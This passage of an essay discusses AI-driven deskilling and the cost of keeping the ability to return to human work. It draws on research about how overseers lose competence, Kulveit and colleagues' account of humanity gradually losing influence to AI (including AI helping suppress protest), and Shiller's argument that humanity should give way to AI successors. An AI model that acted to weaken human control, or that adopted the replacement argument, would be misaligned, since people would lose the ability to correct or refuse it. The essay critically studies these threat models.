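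Those numbers are illustrative, and the effect doesn't occur with every tool. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, so improving them would be a reason to keep more experts. Gan and Gan also found that the organisation could partly compensate during a failure by flagging more work as suspect. If it accepted false alarms on 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent, it would catch 50.6 per cent of errors on the first day. Requiring it to always be able to catch at least half of errors would raise its total costs by about 15 per cent with the best checker and wouldn't raise them with the weaker ones. The law doesn't set such a minimum. The European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, but Gan and Gan note that it doesn't specify how they should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

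The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, expects expertise to move from producing work to appraising it. He cites a 2024 study in which programmers with an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time checking it. This reasonably describes people who already know how to program, but it fits newcomers less well, since Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned least about finding errors when AI wrote the code. Gan and Gan think that simulations and designed exercises might replace some ordinary practice, as they do in parts of medical training. Trainers in each field would still need to check whether the exercises included enough of the unusual cases that come up in real work.

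Earlier tools mostly left this judgement to people. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept that writing and calculation reorganised human thinking more than they damaged it, but point out that AI also compares evidence and recommends conclusions. They warn of a "Sovereignty Trap", in which reclaiming independent judgement becomes too difficult. Their paper is theoretical and does not estimate how difficult it would be. The warning is still relevant here because, without independent judgement, many of the 30 per cent of regrets in the example might go unnoticed.

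### Deskilling as a normal part of progress

Many people think this is too gloomy, and they have good historical reasons. The economist David Autor (2024) observes that expertise is always changing. Farriery, typesetting and fur-trapping once paid well, but machines or new tastes have since removed most of the demand for them. Many of today's best-paid jobs, such as oncologist and software engineer, did not exist until inventions created a need for them.

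Appiah makes the same case about culture. Middle-class families in nineteenth-century Europe often heard a symphony by playing it themselves, two people at one piano. The gramophone ended that, and people lost an intimate knowledge of the music, but they could hear a whole orchestra and far more composers. He thinks most deskilling is benign in the long run, but he worries about two kinds. Erosive deskilling wears away abilities that people rarely need but must have in an emergency. Constitutive deskilling weakens capacities such as judgement and empathy, which he regards as part of being human.

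Appiah argues that a skill kept in reserve for emergencies only has to exist somewhere. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, and they manage because botanists can. Similarly, a few naval officers who can use a sextant may be enough to guide a fleet that has lost satellite navigation. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants every citizen to stay good at everything. In the option-value example, it means that the upkeep can be small.

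A tiny reserve of people who can still do the work without AI saves a craft from extinction, but it lets a country return quickly only if the craft needs few practitioners. One navigator can guide a ship with thousands of people aboard, but looking after thousands of patients takes many nurses. If 1 per cent of a country's nurses kept the ability to work without AI, and their number tripled every five years like the welders' in the earlier example, restoring the whole profession would take about 21 years. With a 10 per cent reserve it would take a little over ten.

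The reserve also has to be outside whatever failed. The Naval Academy could turn to the merchant service for celestial navigation, and people who can't recognise an elm can ask a botanist. If AI had taken over all these fields at once, neither would have anyone to ask. A society that can preserve only some trades should probably start with those the others need in order to restart, such as electrical work, toolmaking and teaching, even if other trades are closer to dying out.

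In Autor's examples, as with punched cards, people moved from old human work to new human work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may break this pattern, because it could learn the new jobs as easily as the old ones. They could be wrong, as people who predicted the end of work have been before. A farrier in 1900 could hardly have imagined the job of software engineer. Still, anyone who relies on this history should check whether the people whose work AI takes over are becoming good at something else.

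### Dependence that takes away the power to return

Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments currently need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. People can vote or boycott a company, but the need for their cooperation also protects them, even in countries without elections, because a ruler can't rule for long if soldiers and workers refuse to cooperate. People rarely notice this protection because it has always been there. If AI supplied the labour, the taxes and the security forces, the protection would weaken, and votes and boycotts would count for less too.

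Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that no longer depend on their citizens to states that live on oil money, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. The usual remedies could make the problem worse. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Losing influence in one area also makes it easier to lose influence in others, as when companies enriched by AI spend money on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible without any AI system seeking power.

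In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport recalls the Marxist economist Harry Braverman's 1974 argument that companies use technology to deskill workers and that deskilled workers are easier to control. This argument bears most directly on the power to return to human work. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so workers who can't do the job without the machine have little to bargain with when they ask for its removal. That is a problem whether or not one accepts Braverman's politics.

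Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society moving towards disaster with little resistance. All the feedback loops they describe make things worse, but historically people have also organised against technologies, regulated them and changed their minds about them. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail. He therefore thinks fear of advanced AI could set off large social conflicts before AI has taken over much work, and that the path could branch or reverse.

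He is right that resistance is likely, and Kulveit and colleagues also think intervention is still possible. But they explain why resistance might fail. Firms and countries that refuse to use AI may lose out to those that use it, and AI could help governments predict and suppress protest. A movement could also win the vote only after the skills were gone, as in the invented glass trade once the last blower had retired. Resistance has the best chance of restoring human work if it comes early, while employers still need workers and the workers still have their skills.

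Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the loss of human influence, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. These measures would give useful warnings, but a government can only find out whether an order to hand work back to people would be obeyed by giving one. It would be best to try this every few years with something modest, such as one city's tax office, while a refusal would still cause only embarrassment.

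### If the successors would be good

If AI successors would live better lives than people do, some philosophers might see little reason to spend anything on keeping a handover reversible. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should eventually bring about its own extinction in favour of such successors. Most people think it is wrong to harm future generations badly for a small gain now. Shiller sees no good reason to take a very different view of failing to make a small sacrifice that would benefit them greatly. Because resources are limited, he thinks people should choose artificial descendants over human ones if the same land and energy could support artificial beings with much better lives.

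He rules out forcing the change on people, and imagines humanity dwindling over generations, with the last people living comfortably among their successors. He also argues that love of our own species is understandable but a weak justification for preserving it. On this view, skills like glassblowing and surgery would be worth keeping only as long as somebody needed them, and the successors would not need them.

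Shiller assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices. If either assumption is wrong, the world might end up with capable machines that feel nothing, or that are cruel. People would want to check these assumptions before acting on his conclusion, and they could act on a bad result only if they could still manage without the machines. Even if his argument for replacing humanity with good successors succeeds, it gives no reason to lose the ability to refuse bad ones.

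*Why I am not a successionist* argues against his conclusion but arrives at a similar requirement. It rejects the idea that people should welcome their own replacement, but accepts a very gradual change in which each generation endorses the next. Endorsement is worth much more from people who could have said no. Suppose a generation in 2100 votes overwhelmingly for AI to keep all the work, and nobody can run a hospital or a power station without it. Many of the voters may sincerely approve, but the result would have been much the same if they hadn't, because voting against would have meant giving up medicine and electricity.

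The capacity to return therefore has to last until people have made the decision, and can lapse afterwards if they decide for succession. This is easier to justify than keeping human crafts alive forever, but it may still be expensive. If the long reflection took 10,000 years, as MacAskill once imagined, about 400 generations would have to pay for drills, apprentices and spare parts that almost none of them would need.
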